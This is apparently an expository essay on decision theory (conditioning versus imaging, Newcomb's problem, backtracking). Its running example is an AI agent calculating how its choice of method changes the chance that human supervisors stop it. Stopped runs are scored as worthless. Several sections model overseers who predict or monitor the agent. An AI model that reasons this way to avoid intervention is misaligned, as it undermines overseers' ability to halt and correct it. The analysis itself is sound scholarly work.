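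Pearl doubts that the answer deserves much trust. In his example, some diners have had a terrible meal at restaurant 1 and wish they had asked their taxi driver for either of the other two restaurants in town. Left to themselves, drivers take 80% of customers to restaurant 1, 10% to restaurant 2 and 10% to restaurant 3. If we know nothing else, all worlds have the same past, and imaging divides restaurant 1's probability between restaurants 2 and 3 in proportion to the probabilities they already have. The probability that the diners would have ended up at restaurant 2 is then 0.50, the same as with conditioning.

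But the same overall figures could arise from two types of driver. One driver in ten is paid by restaurant 3 and takes everybody there. The rest take 8/9 of their customers to restaurant 1 and 1/9 to restaurant 2. A driver of the second type who has to avoid restaurant 1 always goes to restaurant 2. If imaging holds the driver's type fixed, the probability of restaurant 2 is therefore 0.90.

In a debate Pearl then presents, a defender of structural models objects that the figures do not determine the answer, because two accounts of the drivers fit them and give very different answers. Questions about a specific restaurant don't have this problem, since the chance of good food at restaurant 2 is the same on either account. The defender of imaging replies that imaging describes what to believe given the information one has. Someone who believes in the two types of driver should say 0.90, and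 someone with no reason to believe in them can do no better than 0.50.

The defender of imaging also argues that structural models already contain quantities that depend on unobserved mechanisms, such as the probability that an outcome would have been different under another act, and that nobody calls those undefined. The other side answers that a full causal model fixes those quantities but does not specify how drivers behave when they have fewer options. Without that information, one can give only an interval, from the probability of good food under do(restaurant 2) to its probability under do(restaurant 3). Pearl also reports Joyce's more cautious view that supporters of imaging may decline to answer when they don't know enough to say which worlds are nearest.

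Pearl shows that imaging on "restaurant 2 or restaurant 3" amounts to a specific policy in which someone looks at the past, then picks one of the remaining options with the same relative frequencies as before. This may be a sensible forecast of what other people would do, but it is a poor way for an agent to evaluate its own options, because the agent can choose between them and should estimate the results of each separately.

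What looks like a single act can also be a disjunction. Suppose the fast method has two variants, each used half the time for both faulty and sound builds. People stop 75% of faulty builds and 5% of sound builds under the first variant, and 85% and 35% under the second. The averages are still 80% and 20%, so the estimate for "the fast method" remains 0.32. But the estimate is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.19 for the first variant and 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.45 for the second, so an agent that relied on 0.32 would be wrong about either one.

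Some philosophers have extended causal models to cover disjunctions. R. A. Briggs counts "if A or B, C" as true when C is true under do(A), under do(B) and under both together. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, object that Briggs does not justify this rule and admits that it validates a principle most authors reject, that "if A or B, C" implies "if B, C". For example, it may be true that if the agent had either used the fast method or wiped its own disk, it would have used the fast method, but it does not follow that if it had wiped its disk, it would have used the fast method.

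Rosella and Sprenger give a probabilistic version of Briggs's approach. In their example, a captain gives a signal, two soldiers fire and a prisoner dies. Both the soldiers and the rifles are somewhat unreliable. They ask how probable it is, given that the prisoner died, that the prisoner would have lived if at least one soldier had not fired. The same structure would arise if an alarm prompted two supervisors to halt an agent, and we asked whether the agent would have kept running if at least one of them had not acted.

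Three do-operations make the supposition true. The prisoner survives with probability 0.598 if we stop the first soldier from firing, 0.598 if we stop the second, and 0.9 if we stop both. Rosella and Sprenger weight each operation inversely to how many of the original model's causal dependencies it breaks. Stopping one soldier breaks one dependency, and stopping both breaks three, so the weights are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. The weighted average probability of survival is about 0.64.

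Bayesianized imaging gives 0.56 or 0.57, depending on whether worlds where neither soldier fires count among the nearest. Both values are below all three probabilities being combined. Rosella and Sprenger call this paradoxical and conclude that imaging fails for disjunctions. They propose the principle that the probability under a disjunctive intervention must lie between the lowest and highest probabilities under the separate do-operations.

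Imaging has a reasonable defence here. In some of the worlds the evidence leaves open, the first soldier fired and the second did not. The supposition that at least one did not fire is already true in those worlds, so imaging leaves them unchanged. Stopping the first soldier would turn them into worlds where neither soldier fires, which makes the prisoner safer. The proposed principle is compelling if "at least one had not fired" means that someone prevents a shot, but much less so if it describes a condition that may already hold.

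### Backtracking

Holding the past fixed prevents backtracking. Someone who backtracks in the running example might say that if the agent had used the fast method, it would have done so because it was faulty, and so people would probably have stopped it. The do-operation blocks this inference, which conditioning allows.

In Joyce's example, a student named Jacob is cramming frantically before an exam. Cramming helps a little, but it is strong evidence that Jacob has not studied, so learning that he is cramming should lower our confidence that he will pass. Joyce distinguishes the two kinds of evidence by their route through a causal graph. *Front-door* evidence follows the arrows from the cause to its effect. *Back-door* evidence goes against the arrows to a common cause, then along them to the effect by another path.

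To measure the front-door part, Joyce takes the probability of the effect under the do-operation and subtracts a baseline, which averages over the possible acts. For the fast method, this gives:

0.32 − (0.26 × 0.32 + 0.74 × 0.22) = 0.32 − 0.246 = 0.074

Learning that the agent is using the fast method raises the probability of human intervention from 0.246 to 0.615. Of this 0.369 rise, 0.074 is front-door and 0.295 is back-door. The baseline equals the unconditional probability P(I) here only because the fast method adds the same 0.10 for both builds. The two generally differ, and Joyce avoids using P(I) because it may already contain some front-door evidence.

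Joyce argues that this calculation does not depend on any view about what causation is. The front-door part is the same whether one starts from do-operations, nearest worlds or probabilities within causally uniform groups, provided one describes the causes correctly. The do-operation is a way of supposing that an event occurs, treating it as a cause and ignoring what it indicates, so no one has to be able to carry out the operation.

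Joyce thinks imaging does better in one kind of case. A dean hires only professors who are witty or good-looking, two traits that are unrelated in the wider population. Among those hired, good looks are evidence of a poor sense of humour, because anyone who lacks one trait must have the other. No common cause explains the correlation, so adjusting for common causes does not remove it. Imaging can remove it if worlds that agree about the professor's sense of humour count as nearest.

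The way operators keep logs could have the same effect. Suppose a coin flip chooses each agent's method, and operators log a run only if it used the fast method or came from a faulty build. Out of 1,000 runs, they log 500 fast ones and 100 slow ones from faulty builds. People stopped 32% of the logged fast runs and 70% of the logged slow runs, so the fast method looks much safer, although it is riskier for both builds. A third of the logged runs come from faulty builds. If we use that proportion for both methods and apply the original stopping rates, the probability of being stopped is 0.40 for the fast method and 0.30 for the slow one.

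Pearl replies that such cases fall well within the structural account, and this seems right. If we first condition on operators having logged the run and then apply the do-operation, we also get 0.40 and 0.30. Joyce's point holds against the short formula that adjusts for an act's parents, but not against a full causal model.

Ordinary speakers do not always hold the past fixed. In *Back on track*, Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado asked people whether Dan would have died if Bob had not shot. People's answers depended on whether they were also asked what would have caused Bob not to shoot. An operator who asks an agent what would have happened if it had used the slow method may therefore mean to hold the past fixed or to let it vary, and an earlier remark about why the agent might have used that method could change which one the operator means.

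Halpern and Pass define causation without ruling out backtracking in advance. They say A caused B if both happened, A contains nothing superfluous, and there is some fact C such that B would not have happened if A had not happened and C were still true. Their definition works with any theory of conditionals, and with suitable restrictions it agrees with the standard definition for causal models.

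To see what C does, suppose an alarm leads two supervisors to send stop commands, and the first command halts the agent just before the second arrives. The second would have halted the agent even without the first. But if we hold fixed that the second command never took effect, then without the first the agent would have kept running. So the first command caused the halt, and the second did not, because the first did take effect and we therefore cannot hold fixed that it didn't.

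This verdict can change if the conditionals may backtrack. One could then say that without the second command there would have been no alarm, so the first supervisor would not have acted either, and the agent would have kept running. By the same definition, the second command is now a cause too. Backtracking may help show what an event was a sign of, but in this case it makes it harder to tell which supervisor stopped the agent.

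### Nearness without do-operations

Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, try to recover causal reasoning from nearness alone. They describe each world by a list of facts and a list of causal rules. World A is at least as near to the starting world as world B if A shares every rule with the starting world that B does, and differs from it only in facts where B also differs. They represent Lewis's "small miracle", which makes a supposition true while leaving the past alone, as a minimal change to the list of rules.

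They prove that these conditionals can express Halpern's definition of a cause in models without loops, so a do-operation is not essential to that definition. The supposition in these conditionals can also be a disjunction.

Their account does not replace Pearl's constraints as a source of weights for imaging. In one of their examples, pressing a key makes a video game character jump, and nobody has pressed it. In one of the nearest worlds where someone presses the key, the character jumps, but in another it stays still and the rule connecting the key to the jump no longer holds. Neither world is nearer, because the first changes more facts and the second changes more rules. So if someone had pressed the key, the character might have jumped, but it is not true that it would have, unless we also suppose that the rule stays in force.

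Imaging with this ordering would still need weights for the tied worlds, and it could move probability to worlds where people no longer respond to the agent as they usually do. Pearl's derivation avoids this because it uses the stopping rates from the original model throughout. Checking a conditional in the new account is also PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect no efficient general method for it.

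### Putting the agent's reasoning into the model

The models so far treat the agent's beliefs as correct. Sjölander adds one variable for the agent's own model of the world and another for the decision theory it follows. An agent following the evidential theory maximises its estimate of average utility among those who perform the act, while one following the causal theory maximises its estimate of average utility if everyone performed it. With these variables, we can distinguish a bad rule from a good rule applied to false beliefs. An agent that estimates P(I | do(A)) at 0.615 because its model leaves out the build is making the second mistake.

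Halpern and Piermont prove that if an agent's preferences among do-operations satisfy certain axioms, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility with some causal model, and they describe when that model is unique. The preferences must cover conditional plans, such as "if the build is faulty, set the method to slow, and otherwise set it to fast". In principle, supervisors could use such choices to find out whether the agent thinks its method influences what they do.

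Sjölander also separates an act's average effect from its effect on a particular agent. The estimate of 0.32 averages over agents that people would stop under both methods, only under the fast method, or under neither. Sjölander proposes *personal decision theory*, under which each agent does what is best in its own case. Suppose the fast method is worth 1 more than the slow one and a stop reduces the result by 5. If every agent uses the fast method, the average result is 1 − 0.32 × 5 = −0.6. If only the 10% for whom the method makes the difference switch to the slow one, people still stop 22% of agents, and the average result is 0.90 − 0.22 × 5 = −0.2.

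Sjölander proves that no decision theory does better than the personal one on average, and that the causal theory does at least as well as the evidential one. But the proof assumes that agents' models are correct, so under the personal theory each agent must know exactly how every act would turn out for it. A real agent can at most condition on what it has learned about itself before applying the do-operation.

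The proof also assumes that the agent's decision theory affects its utility only through its acts. Sjölander's version of Newcomb's problem breaks this assumption because it includes an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. If one box holds a thousand pounds and the other may hold a million, the causal theory does better on average than the evidential theory only if adopting it instead raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing by less than 0.001.

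Supervisors who know how an agent makes decisions could create a similar arrow, for instance by watching some kinds of agent more closely before those agents act. P(I | do(A)) does not include how adopting a decision theory affects this monitoring, because setting the method does not change the agent's decision theory.

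## Cases in which the two methods disagree

Conditioning and imaging disagree when an act is evidence of something that influences human intervention other than through the act. In the cases below, imaging holds the past fixed, meaning everything the act does not influence. The numbers are again invented unless a source is named.

### A common cause that exaggerates or reverses the effect

In the running example, the fast method is a sign of a fault, so conditioning gives a gap of 0.50 between the agent's two methods, while imaging gives 0.10. Pearl lists odd policies that would follow from choosing acts by conditional probability. Patients would avoid doctors to make serious illness less likely, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. In the running example, though, conditioning at least gets the direction of the effect right.

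Conditioning can also get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose the stopping rates for the two methods are swapped within each build, perhaps because a fast run is often over before anyone reacts. People then stop faulty builds 70% of the time under the fast method and 80% under the slow one, and sound builds 10% of the time under the fast method and 20% under the slow one. The fast method therefore lowers the probability of human intervention by 0.10 for both builds.

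The credence in a fault is still 0.692 given the fast method and 0.027 given the slow one, so conditioning gives:

P(I | A) = 0.7 × 0.692 + 0.1 × 0.308 = 0.515

P(I | not-A) = 0.8 × 0.027 + 0.2 × 0.973 = 0.216

Imaging keeps the credence in a fault at 0.2:

P(I \ A) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.22

P(I \ not-A) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

According to conditioning, the fast method raises the probability of intervention by 0.30, but according to imaging, it lowers that probability by 0.10. Operators could make the same mistake as the agent. In a thousand runs, people stop 134 of the 260 that use the fast method and 160 of the 740 that use the slow one, for a total of 294 interventions. If the operators banned the fast method because of these figures, the total would rise to 320.

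The reversal can occur even when builds differ less than they do here. The news about the build adds 0.6 times the difference in the credence in a fault, and the sign flips once this amount exceeds 0.10. If faulty builds picked the fast method 70% of the time and sound ones 30%, the fast method would still appear, under conditioning, to raise the probability of intervention by 0.06. At 60% and 40%, conditioning would give the correct direction.

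Statisticians call this pattern *Simpson's paradox*, although some use the name for any case where the overall association differs from the association within groups (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999, *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*). In Pearl's version, doctors who relied on conditional probabilities would recommend a drug to men and to women, but not to patients of undisclosed gender. An agent that did the same in the swapped example would expect the fast method to reduce its chance of being stopped if it knew its build, whichever build that was, but to increase that chance if it did not know its build.

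When a reversal occurs, the figures within groups are sometimes the wrong ones to act on. Dong, Cai and Zhao argue in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that common causes cannot explain every case. The same numbers can support the opposite conclusion if the build is replaced with an alarm that goes off in 69.2% of fast runs and 2.7% of slow ones. In this example, people stop 70% of fast runs and 80% of slow runs when the alarm goes off, and 10% and 20% when it doesn't.

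Suppose every probability is the same as before, but the alarm is now an effect of the agent's method. Imaging then no longer holds the alarm fixed. If there are no other common causes, the fast method raises the probability of intervention from 0.216 to 0.515 under both imaging and conditioning. An agent therefore needs to know whether its method affects the alarm before it can tell whether the method raises or lowers the risk of being stopped.

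### An overseer who predicts the act

Suppose instead that, before the agent acts, a single overseer predicts which method it will use and decides to stop the run if the prediction is the fast method (A). The overseer doesn't look at what the agent then does. The prediction is right 90% of the time, whichever method the agent uses. Let q be the agent's credence that it will use A.

| World | Weight before | Conditioned on A | Imaged on A | Imaged on not-A |
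|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, predicted fast, stopped | 0.9q | 0.9 | 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) | 0 |
| Fast, predicted slow, left alone | 0.1q | 0.1 | 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) | 0 |
| Slow, predicted fast, stopped | 0.1(1 − q) | 0 | 0 | 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) |
| Slow, predicted slow, left alone | 0.9(1 − q) | 0 | 0 | 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) |

Conditioning gives a 0.9 probability of intervention for the fast method and 0.1 for the slow one. Imaging moves each world to the one with the same prediction and the other method, so it gives the same number for both:

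P(I \ A) = P(I \ not-A) = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

If q is 0.5, this is 0.5. It is simply the agent's credence that the overseer predicted the fast method.

This case has the structure of Newcomb's problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same reasoning for that problem. Under the definition that Gibbard and Harper used, which Dorst quotes, a state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would obtain under one exactly when it would obtain under the other. The overseer's decision meets this definition, although it is strongly correlated with the act.

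The correlation still has a common cause, which is the agent's way of making decisions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) traces the route in Newcomb's problem. The agent's decision is evidence about its decision rule, which is evidence about how the predictor works and so about the prediction. For a similar reason, an agent's choice is evidence about what its twin will do. An overseer who predicted the agent by running a copy of it would create the same kind of correlation.

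The imaged estimate depends on q because the agent's expectation of what it will do is also its evidence about the prediction. The estimates for the fast and slow methods therefore change together as the agent makes up its mind. If the agent becomes 99% sure that it will use the fast method, the estimate is 0.89 for either method, and if it becomes 99% sure that it will use the slow one, the estimate is 0.11 for either. Conditioning gives 0.9 for the fast method and 0.1 for the slow one, as long as the agent is not completely certain of its choice.

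The overseer's predictions must be 90% accurate for each of the agent's methods separately. If the agent uses the fast method in one run out of ten, an overseer who always predicts the slow method is right 90% of the time but never intervenes. Conditioning and imaging then both give an intervention probability of 0 for both the fast and the slow method.

Imaging and conditioning can disagree even when the predictor is only moderately accurate. Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with Newcomb's structure are fairly common, because many everyday predictions are substantially better than random. If the overseer predicts correctly 60% of the time for each method the agent might use, conditioning gives a gap of 0.2 in the probability of intervention, while imaging still gives none.

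Many overseers would presumably both predict and react. Suppose this overseer also stops half of the fast runs they failed to predict. Conditioning then gives 0.95 for the fast method and 0.10 for the slow one. With q at 0.5, imaging gives 0.75 and 0.50. This gap of 0.25 comes entirely from the overseer's reaction.

### An observation the overseer shares

The correlation can also come from something the agent and the overseer have both seen. Suppose that in 40% of runs, both receive a warning that a disk is failing. The agent uses the fast method in 80% of runs with a warning, to finish in time, and in 30% of runs without one. The overseer stops 70% of runs with a warning, to protect the data, and 10% of those without. The agent's choice of method does not affect the overseer's decision.

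Before the agent checks its messages, its credence that there is a warning is 0.40. This rises to 0.32/0.50 = 0.64 given the fast method and falls to 0.08/0.50 = 0.16 given the slow one. Conditioning therefore gives:

P(I | A) = 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.484

P(I | not-A) = 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.84 = 0.196

Imaging gives 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.34 for both methods.

Suppose the agent reads a warning and conditions on it. In all the worlds that remain, the overseer has the warning too and stops the run with probability 0.7. The agent might still use either method, but its choice provides no further evidence about the warning. Conditioning and imaging therefore both give 0.7, whichever method the agent chooses. If the agent finds no warning, they both give 0.1.

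Imaging and conditioning disagree again if the component that calculates the estimate has no access to the message. A component trained on logs that record methods and stops, but not warnings, would still output 0.484 and 0.196 after the agent had read its messages.

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes robots with a similar split. Half of them like smoking, but the part of each robot that holds its beliefs does not know whether that robot does. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes. The robots that like smoking value it at 10 and destruction at −100, and all the robots occasionally smoke at random.

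If these robots condition, smoking looks dangerous, because those that like it would otherwise smoke more often. The robots that like smoking end up smoking only slightly more often than the others, at a rate where smoking and not smoking look equally good. With these values, the probability of destruction is then 0.6 given smoking and 0.5 given not smoking, so the extra expected loss of 0.1 × 100 cancels the pleasure of 10. Imaging gives 0.5 for both. The essay suggests that the two methods might agree for an ideal agent that could condition on every input to its decision. Commenters dispute what the example shows.

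An observation can remove a spurious correlation between an act and an outcome without revealing their common cause. In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) discusses a gene that causes both smoking and cancer in a world where smoking is harmless. Conditioning on the gene removes the correlation between smoking and cancer. So does conditioning on a craving for cigarettes, if the gene influences smoking only through the craving.

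The same works in the running example if the build influences the method only through an urge to hurry that the agent can notice. Suppose the agent uses the fast method in 95% of runs with the urge and 5% of runs without it. To match the original figures, about 94% of faulty builds and 6% of sound ones must have the urge. An agent that notices the urge should be 81% confident that it is faulty, and its choice of method is then no further evidence about its build. Conditioning and imaging both give 0.69 for the fast method and 0.59 for the slow one, even though the agent still does not know which build it is.

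*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) discusses Ellery Eells's argument that agents who know their own beliefs and desires always have an observation of this kind. This claim matters for choosing between evidential and causal decision theory.

### Conditions for agreement

Let z stand for a possible combination of all the causes of human intervention that the act does not influence. The two estimates are then:

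P(I | A) = the sum, over all z, of P(I | z and A) × P(z | A)

P(I \ A) = the sum, over all z, of P(I | z and A) × P(z)

They differ only in the weights on z, so either of two conditions is enough to make them equal:

- **The act carries no news about the other causes.** P(z | A) equals P(z) for every z. This holds if a coin chooses the method, and it holds in the disk example once the agent has read its messages.
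- **The other causes make no difference given the act.** P(I | z and A) is the same for every z. This would hold if people stopped half of all fast runs, chosen by lot, whatever else they knew about them.

Subtracting one formula from the other gives the size of the disagreement:

P(I | A) − P(I \ A) = the covariance of P(A | z) and P(I | z and A), divided by P(A)

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, here across the values of z. In the running example it is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.0768. Dividing this by 0.26 gives 0.295, the difference between 0.615 and 0.32. Conditioning gives a higher estimate than imaging when the agents most inclined to do A are also the ones people would be most likely to stop for doing it.

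The conditions for agreement have to hold for each act separately. Suppose people look for symptoms of a fault only when an agent uses the fast method, and stop 10% of slow runs regardless of build. Conditioning and imaging then both give a 0.10 probability of intervention for the slow method, but for the fast method conditioning still gives 0.615 and imaging 0.32.

The estimates can also agree when both conditions fail. Greenland and colleagues point out that several differences between two groups may balance out. Suppose that morning, afternoon and night shifts each supervise a third of runs. Agents use the fast method in 10% of morning runs, 40% of afternoon runs and 70% of night runs. People stop 20% of morning runs, 80% of afternoon runs and 20% of night runs, regardless of the method. The method is evidence about the shift, and the shift affects the probability of intervention, but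 imaging and conditioning both give 0.40 whichever method the agent uses.

This kind of agreement is easily lost. If the agent learns only that it is not running at night, conditioning gives 0.68 for the fast method and imaging gives 0.50. Balancing also requires a common cause with at least three possible values. If the common cause has only two, such as a faulty build and a sound build, the two estimates for an act always differ when both conditions fail for that act.

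Some of the other causes may satisfy one condition and some the other. A theorem by Robins, presented by Greenland and colleagues, covers this situation. Suppose the agent has conditioned on some observations, and the remaining causes fall into two groups. The causes in the first group are independent of the act, given the observations. Those in the second make no difference to human intervention, given the observations, the act and the causes in the first group. The agent can then ignore both groups, and conditioning on the act gives the same estimate as imaging on it.

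For example, a supervisor's tiredness might affect how often they stop runs but not which method agents use. The team that trained an agent might influence its method but not affect whether people stop it, given the method and the supervisor's tiredness. If these are the only remaining causes, the agent doesn't need to know either of them.

An odds ratio can be different within groups than it is overall, even when no common cause distorts the association. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, half the population has some trait, and it is equally common among treated and untreated people. The outcome occurs in 80% of treated and 60% of untreated people with the trait, in 40% of treated and 20% of untreated people without it, and in 60% of treated and 40% of untreated people overall. The difference is 20 percentage points in every comparison, but the odds ratio is 2.67 within each group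 and 2.25 overall. Someone who tested for a distorting common cause by comparing odds ratios in a supervised agent's logs could therefore conclude that conditioning and imaging disagree when they do not.

### Backtracking in the prediction case

Imaging disagrees with conditioning about the predicting overseer because it holds the prediction fixed. A different choice of nearest worlds can remove the disagreement.

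Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals Without Miracles or Backtracking*, imagines two people talking on top of a building with no safety net below. One says that the other would die if they jumped. The other replies that they have no death wish, so if they were to jump, there would be a safety net and they would live. Neither seems to have said anything false. The second speaker backtracks by changing the earlier facts so that jumping makes sense.

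*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) defines this kind of supposition precisely for causal models. One keeps all the causal laws and changes the background conditions that led to the event, rather than replacing the mechanism that produces it. The changed conditions should stay close to the actual ones.

Now apply this to the overseer. If the agent had used the other method, its disposition would have been different, and the overseer would have read that disposition as well or as badly as they read the actual one. A world where the agent uses the slow method and the overseer predicts it correctly then moves to one where the agent uses the fast method and the overseer predicts that correctly. A world with a wrong prediction moves to another with a wrong prediction. The estimates become:

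P(I \ A) = 0.9q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9

P(I \ not-A) = 0.1q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1

These probabilities match those from conditioning for every value of q. Imaging now holds fixed whether the prediction is right, and the act is not evidence about that, because the overseer is equally accurate about both methods. If the overseer were right about 90% of fast runs and only 70% of slow ones, then with q at 0.5 this form of imaging would give 0.80 for the fast method, while conditioning would still give 0.90.

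Describing the possibilities as "right prediction" and "wrong prediction" does not by itself produce this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses those two states for Newcomb's problem but holds the past fixed. The probability that the prediction would be right if you took one box then equals the probability that the predictor expected you to take one box, and taking both boxes still scores higher. Halpern and Pass note that one can move smoothly between allowing and forbidding backtracking by choosing which variables to fix. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is between fixing the prediction and fixing its accuracy.

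Ordinary English usage does not settle whether to backtrack. *Two-boxing is irrational* considers the sentence "If I were to one-box, the predictor would have predicted that I would". Without backtracking, the sentence is false when said by someone who will take both boxes, even if the predictor is never wrong. The paper doubts that this is the only way to read the sentence. According to Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, many philosophers have thought that the right choice in Newcomb's problem depends on whether backtracking is plausible.

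Backtracking does not always make imaging agree with conditioning. In the running example, suppose that whenever we imagine the agent using the fast method, we explain it by a fault. All the weight of the slow worlds then moves to faulty builds, which gives P(I \ A) = 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.75. The original imaged estimate was 0.32 and conditioning gives 0.615, so backtracking overshoots the conditional estimate.

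### The estimates compared

These are the probabilities of human intervention under the fast and slow methods when imaging holds the past fixed. In the prediction case, q is 0.5.

| Case | What the method is a sign of | Conditioning: fast | Conditioning: slow | Gap | Imaging: fast | Imaging: slow | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause exaggerates the effect | The build | 0.615 | 0.116 | +0.50 | 0.32 | 0.22 | +0.10 |
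| Common cause reverses the effect | The build | 0.515 | 0.216 | +0.30 | 0.22 | 0.32 | −0.10 |
| Overseer predicts the method | The prediction | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shared warning, before the agent checks | The warning | 0.484 | 0.196 | +0.29 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Shared warning, after the agent reads it | Nothing relevant | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

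## Which estimate should guide the agent's choice

Conditioning and imaging can lead an agent to opposite choices. Suppose that in the running example, a run that nobody stops is worth 10 under the fast method (A) and 8 under the slow one, and a stopped run is worth 0. The scores are then:

| Estimate used | Fast method | Slow method | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.385 × 10 = 3.85 | 0.884 × 8 = 7.07 | Slow |
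| Imaging | 0.68 × 10 = 6.80 | 0.78 × 8 = 6.24 | Fast |

Imaging and conditioning disagree over a wide range of values. If an unstopped slow run is worth 8, the fast method scores higher under imaging once an unstopped fast run is worth more than 9.2, but under conditioning only once it is worth more than 18.4.

All four scores are accurate averages. In the original process, agents that pick the fast method earn 3.85 on average, and agents that pick the slow one earn 7.07. If the operators set the method for everybody, the average would be 6.80 with the fast method and 6.24 with the slow one. The dispute is over which pair should matter to an agent choosing a method.

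### The causal argument

A causal decision theorist can argue for the fast method as follows:

1. Nothing the agent does now can change its build.
2. Conditioning on the slow method lowers the agent's credence in a fault from 0.20 to 0.03, and conditioning on the fast method raises it to 0.69.
3. Much of the slow method's advantage under conditioning is therefore good news about the build, which using the slow method does nothing to bring about.
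4. An agent should value an act for what it would bring about, and ignore what it indicates about things the agent cannot affect.
5. So the agent should keep its credence in a fault at 0.20 when it scores either method, and the fast method then scores higher.

Evidential decision theorists can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. Lewis defended that step by charging that their theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Richard Jeffrey, who developed the evidential theory, saw no real difference between preferring something as a news item and preferring it as an act, since the agent makes the news.

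In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow argues against Jeffrey with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is barely better than chance. On a game show, one door hides $10,000 and another hides either $1,000,000 or nothing. Contestants may open both doors or only the one that might hide the million. The producers put the million there if their software predicted that the contestant would open only that door, and the software is right 51% of the time about either choice.

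Conditioning scores opening one door at 0.51 × 1,000,000 = 510,000 and opening both at 0.49 × 1,010,000 + 0.51 × 10,000 = 500,000. A contestant who follows these scores opens one door and gives up a guaranteed $10,000, gaining only slightly more confidence that the producers have already placed the $1,000,000.

The argument for opening both doors is stronger than the argument for the fast method. Opening both pays $10,000 more wherever the million is, but the better method for the agent depends on its build:

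| Build | Score of the fast method | Score of the slow method |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 |
| Sound | 0.8 × 10 = 8.0 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |

The fast method is better only if the agent's credence in a fault is below 2/3. The causal argument therefore depends on that credence staying near 0.20 while the agent deliberates, but the credence may change.

### Whether agents that follow the news do better

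Nozick presented two arguments about his problem, both of which Sjölander describes as seemingly valid. One is that taking both boxes pays more whatever the predictor did. The other is that people who take one box nearly always find the large prize there. Evidential decision theorists build on the second argument and point out that agents who follow their theory end up richer. On the game show, contestants who open one door take home $510,000 on average, $10,000 more than those who open both.

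Causal decision theorists reply that this comparison is unfair. Out of a thousand contestants who opened one door, 510 had a million dollars waiting, compared with 490 out of a thousand who opened both. Among contestants who had a million waiting, those who opened both doors got $10,000 more than those who opened one, and the same is true among contestants with no million waiting. The producers were more generous to the contestants who opened one door, but that does not show that those contestants chose well.

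Whether this reply is enough for a supervised agent depends on what people respond to. Suppose first that people respond only to the build and the method, as in the running example. If every agent conditioned, they would all use the slow method and earn an average of 6.24, whereas if every agent imaged, they would all use the fast method and average 6.80. Imaging does better here, even though past runs with the slow method went better than past runs with the fast one.

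The result reverses when the overseer acts only on a prediction that is right 90% of the time. Agents that image use the fast method and earn 1.0 on average, while agents that condition use the slow method and earn 7.2. A causal decision theorist can agree that, before the overseer makes the prediction, an agent would do better to become one that conditions, because that would affect the prediction. Once the overseer has decided, though, the causal argument for the fast method applies again.

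*Cheating Death in Damascus* treats results of this kind as a reason to look for a third theory. Functional decision theory also counts dependencies between an agent's decision and other things that reflect the same reasoning, such as an accurate prediction of that decision. Its agents can therefore do better than both causal and evidential agents when accurate predictors are around. A full statement of the theory would need to explain what would follow if a given algorithm had a different output and when two algorithms are similar enough to count as the same, both of which are hard to explain.

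### What a reflective agent already knows

Some evidential decision theorists deny that their theory recommends managing the news. According to the *tickle defence*, which Ellery Eells developed, an agent that examines itself before choosing notices a "tickle", such as an inclination towards one act. Once the agent conditions on the tickle, its choice provides no further evidence about anything else.

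We can test this on the version of the running example with an urge to hurry. For an agent that notices the urge, the fast method scores 3.14 and the slow one 3.31, whether the agent conditions or images. An agent that notices no urge has a credence of 0.014 in a fault, and for it the fast method scores 7.91 and the slow one 7.13. Under both estimates, agents with the urge should use the slow method and agents without it should use the fast one, so both should act against their inclinations.

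If agents took this advice, the old correlation between build and method would disappear from the logs. The advice would still be good, because the urge would be just as strong a sign of a fault. Following it would earn 6.84 on average, slightly more than the 6.80 from always using the fast method.

Gallow accepts that tickles sometimes carry the relevant information but gives three reasons to doubt that they always do:

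- Agents may not be able to observe their own beliefs and desires.
- Agents who can observe them may not know exactly how they lead to a choice. The choice then still provides news.
- A theory of rational choice should also evaluate acts that an agent performs without reflection, when it has not looked for a tickle.

A defender could answer the last point by treating the evidential theory purely as a guide to deliberation, but the other two points apply to agents that deliberate carefully. They are also plausible for software. Two builds with the same beliefs, values and method of calculation will choose the same way, so their choices can't be used to tell them apart. If their choices do distinguish them, the builds must differ in something that leads to the choice. The tickle defence works only if the agent can detect that difference.

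### Whether conditioning on common causes is enough

A broader version of the defence says that evidential decision theorists can reproduce good causal reasoning by conditioning on common causes, whether or not those causes are tickles. Vassend argues that this fails even in ordinary cases without predictors or common causes. The main example is a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes. If you know nothing about computers, you should leave it alone, because doing so will not change how it works and trying to repair it would probably make it worse.

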